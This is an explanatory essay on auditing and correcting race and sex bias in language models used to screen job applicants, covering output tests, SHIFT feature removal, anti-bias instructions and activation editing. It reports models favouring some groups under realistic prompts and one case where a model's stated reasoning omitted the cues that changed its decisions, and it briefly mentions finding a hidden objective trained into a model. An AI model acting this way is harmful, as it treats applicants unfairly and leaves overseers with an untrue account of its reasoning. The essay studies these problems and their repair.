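Automated search can also miss biases. A language model proposes only factors it rates as plausible, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. With 100 possible cues on a CV, there are 4,950 pairs. Testing each CV with no cue, with every single cue and with every pair takes 5,051 versions, or about five million runs for 1,000 CVs. There are 161,700 combinations of three. A good account of how the tested model works might point an auditor to a combination that matters, such as a career break on a CV with a woman's name.

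Audits cover only the attributes and conditions that someone tests, so auditors can also miss a bias that they are looking for. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias by race or sex with simple prompts, but a good deal with realistic ones.

### Auditing a model and auditing a manager

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than when people decide. A manager accused of discriminating against a woman can nearly always name a legitimate reason for rejecting her, and may sincerely believe it. Nobody can test that reason by presenting the same applicant as a man and having the manager decide afresh.

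A trained model gives an investigator more to work with than a human decision-maker does. She can examine people's choices of the outcome it predicts, the inputs it receives and the past cases it learned from. She can retrain it with another outcome, or without a certain input, and see how much of the gap between groups disappears. She can also run the finished model twice on the same application, changing one detail. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that reading the code won't tell her what the model will do, but they argue that she can experiment with it, which she can't do with a manager's mind.

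This argument is strong for biases that somebody already suspects, but it applies less to those nobody has thought of, although researchers can test many hypotheses more easily when experiments are easy to run.

Finding a model's bias also depends on access to the model and its training data, as Kleinberg and colleagues stress. They want rules that require firms to keep both and let investigators examine them. Without such rules, bias may be harder to find in a model than in a manager, whom a court can at least question.

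Outsiders with partial access to a model can answer only some questions about its bias. Bommasani and colleagues could find the gaps at pymetrics but not their cause, because they could not observe how the company built its models. An employer that rents a general language model can swap the names on CVs to see whether the scores change, but it can't retrain the model without part of its training text, or check whether the gap in the scores exceeds the gap in that text. In both cases the obstacle is secrecy, which a developer could remove without understanding its own model any better.

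### Reading a model to find a bias nobody named

Complete knowledge of how a model works would expose every bias in it, almost by definition, but nobody has such knowledge of a large network. The practical question is whether researchers can use today's partial knowledge to find biases that output tests miss.

Most current tools need someone to name the attribute first. A probe for sex, for example, has to be trained on examples labelled by sex. But in a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, teams with access to a model's internals and training data uncovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into it, while a team without that access failed.

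Karvonen and Marks tried to use models' internal features to predict which models would show bias. They took models that looked unbiased in simple tests and ranked internal features by their influence on the choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more features related to race or sex near the top seemed to show larger gaps between groups under realistic conditions. But the sample was small and there were many ways to do the analysis, so selective choices could have produced the pattern. Attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. They present the work as exploratory, and it started from two attributes, race and sex, chosen in advance.

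Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made a more direct attempt with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do as well in training by recognising sex as by recognising profession.

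The classifier mostly learned to recognise sex. On a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses, it was right about the profession 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's sex 87.4% of the time.

SHIFT tries to remove such a cue in three steps, with an optional fourth:

1. Sparse autoencoders split the language model's activity into features, and the researchers estimate how much each one contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data. In this experiment, 67 features mattered.
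2. A person reads passages of ordinary text that activate each feature, looks at which words the feature promotes, and judges whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies.
3. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. They can then train the classifier further on the same one-sided data, to recover any accuracy it lost.

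| Classifier | Right about profession | Answer matches sex (chance is 50%) | Right about profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of sex and profession the classifier handles least well.

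The training data contained no male nurses or female professors, so the classifier could not have learned from it to rely on profession rather than sex. SHIFT still nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, and it used no labels for sex. When Marks and colleagues did use such labels to pick the 55 features most responsible for recognising sex, overall accuracy was the same, but accuracy in the worst group was lower, at 62.9%.

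However, the researchers who read the features had also planted the cue, so the experiment doesn't show that someone with no reason to suspect the model was using sex would have removed the same features.

The test may also have been too easy. An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports training a classifier without sparse autoencoders, on the one-sided biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted. The classifier identified the profession correctly 93.7% of the time overall and 89.2% in the worst group. It used an earlier layer of Pythia than the original classifier did. At the original layer, deleting the words gave only 86.5%, a little below SHIFT without retraining.

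The post also shows that SHIFT got much of its effect from features close to individual words. Removing only the ten features located where the model first represents each word gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Removing only the other 45 features gave 84% and 58.5%. The author concludes that the biographies are a poor test of SHIFT, which might still work well elsewhere.

Deleting words requires someone to know which words carry the cue, while reading the features could reveal a cue no one knew about, which would be an advantage in hiring. But if SHIFT works only for cues that consist of single words, it won't help with the biases that are hardest to find in other ways. For example, a penalty for career breaks that applies only to women doesn't depend on any single word.

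Results on larger models are mixed. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SHIFT on two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Removing features raised accuracy in the worst group from 4.1% to 43.7% in the smaller model and from 23.4% to 67.9% in the larger one. Neither would make a usable classifier, since guessing would give about 50%. Retraining afterwards raised the figures to 92.4% and 90.3%, but a simpler method based on probes reached 87.5% and 91.0%.

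Yin and colleagues propose a faster way to find the influential features. It took 107 seconds on the larger model, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Those times exclude the work of a person, who still has to read through the features. In their version, the person looks specifically for features that correlate with gender.

Attempts to automate SHIFT have also moved away from finding unnamed biases. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human reader with a language model. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, selects features with a probe trained to predict the unwanted attribute, so the tester has to specify that attribute first.

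The resulting score is also unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that at the usual setting the score fell during training for two of four autoencoders, as if training had made them worse. This fault in the benchmark score doesn't undermine the original experiment, but it makes it harder to tell whether newer autoencoders would do this job better.

Fully understanding a model would probably reveal its remaining biases, but it is mostly unproven that existing tools can do this. SHIFT shows that a person can sometimes recognise an unwanted cue by reading a model's features. No result described here shows an auditor using a hiring model's internals to find a bias that output tests had missed.

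### Instructions that worked only in simple tests

Once an employer has found a bias in a language model, the easiest fix is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies had found that this worked, and Karvonen and Marks tested whether it still did under conditions closer to real hiring.

The models screened job applicants by deciding whether to interview each one. They were given real information technology résumés, with names and pronouns changed to suggest a Black or white applicant and a man or a woman. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. One explicitly prohibited discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

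With simple prompts, anti-bias instructions kept gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only applicants in the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even with the anti-bias instructions still in place.

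The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description of its culture and allowed only a "yes" or "no" answer. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and the gap reached 15 points for one combination of model, context and instruction.

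Whenever the added context produced a bias, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted it. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced bias in the same direction. The study did not compare the models with their training data, so it does not show whether training amplified an existing preference or formed a new one.

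Small changes to the prompt had effects that would be hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to write brief reasoning removed the gap in the Meta test, and adding the demand for selectivity brought it back. In one condition, changing the name and pronouns flipped Claude Sonnet 4's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning did not mention race or sex for any of them.

More recent studies also find that instructions are unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese prompts and résumés in the standard Japanese format. The models favoured women, and an instruction to be fair did not overcome the effect of the name. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), no prompt reduced bias consistently. Asking for an explanation also made a model up to 40% less likely to hire anyone, so an employer trying to reduce bias this way could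 end up hiring far fewer people.

Hiding names is another simple repair, but other clues remain. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) studies bias that enters through subtle cultural markers in anonymised résumés. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

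### Editing race and sex inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then tried to neutralise race and sex inside four open models. At each layer, a model represents each word or piece of a word by a long list of activations. One can treat such a list as a point in space, and earlier research suggests that moving in a certain direction in that space often corresponds to changing one concept, such as sex. The edit has four steps, which they carried out separately for race and sex at every layer:

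1. **Average the activations of each group.** They ran the model on invented decision scenarios from an earlier study, which differed in the race or sex of the person described, and computed the average activations for each group.
2. **Find the direction.** They subtracted one group's average from the other's and divided each number by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary widely anyway would not dominate. They then scaled the result to a length of 1. Call this direction *u*.
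3. **Find the midpoint.** They measured how far each group's average lies along *u* and took the halfway point, *b*.
4. **Move every activation to the midpoint.** While the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces each list of activations *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*, where *v*·*u* is the position of *v* along the direction.

Suppose each applicant has only two activations, which average (5, 5) for women and (2, 1) for men, with equal standard deviations. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the women's average lies at 7 and the men's at 2, so the midpoint is 4.5. An applicant with activations of (6, 3) lies at 6, which is 1.5 past the midpoint. The edit subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (5.1, 1.8), which lies at the midpoint. It changes nothing at right angles to *u*, so any information stored there survives.

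The choice of the midpoint matters because setting the position to zero would push both groups outside the model's usual range of 2 to 7. In early trials, that simpler edit impaired the Gemma 3 models so severely that they stopped giving valid answers.

The edit shrank the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It worked with different companies' descriptions and when the models were told to be selective. It also reduced the gaps caused by colleges, although the directions came from scenarios unrelated to colleges. This suggests that the models were responding to the race a college implied, not just to its prestige or location.

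Changing this information changed the models' decisions, so the edit also shows that the models were using it, or something closely tied to it. A successful probe does not show whether a model uses the information.

The edit had drawbacks that varied by model. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The acceptance rates come from the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
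|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

With simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks think the larger changes with realistic prompts come mainly from correcting bias. That can't be the whole explanation for Gemma 3 12B. If two groups of equal size are 12 points apart and both end up at the higher rate, the average rises by 6 points. A 12-point gap between men and women would add another 6, for a total of 12, but this model's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. The edit seems to have made it more lenient in general. An employer could still use the model, but would have to check how many applicants it now accepts and whether they are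 the right ones.

The experiment covered two racial groups, two sexes and résumés from one field, and the prompts typically had no detailed job description. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. Karvonen and Marks describe a similar edit by other researchers that removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and transferred poorly between prompts, so success may depend on details of the method.

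It is also unclear how much else such an edit removes. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) studies how to remove bias without destroying a model's ability to recognise demographic groups. A hiring model may need that ability to read a CV correctly, for instance when an applicant has worked in women's health.

### How much understanding a repair needs

Karvonen and Marks removed most of a known bias without knowing how the models weigh a résumé. They needed access to the activations and examples that differed in race and sex, which is a small part of what it would take to explain a decision. Other repairs need even less. A vendor can change the outcome a model predicts, move a cutoff or reweight the training data without looking at the activations.

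Readable models do have an advantage. In the pneumonia case, changing one weight was enough to correct the asthma pattern, whereas a network would have needed retraining. Opacity makes it harder to target a repair and to know how far it extends. Karvonen and Marks's edit carried over from invented scenarios to real résumés and from names to colleges, which is some evidence that it reached the source of the bias. But they learned this by testing outputs, as they would have with any other repair.

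Secrecy is a harder barrier to overcome, because an employer that rents a closed model can't edit its activations. It has to rely on the developer, or on instructions and anonymised CVs. Even a developer with full access would have to know which bias to remove. Neutralising race and sex might leave unchanged the age bias that Bone and colleagues found in post-trained models. A developer could try to compute a direction for age in the same way, but only after someone had thought to test for age bias.
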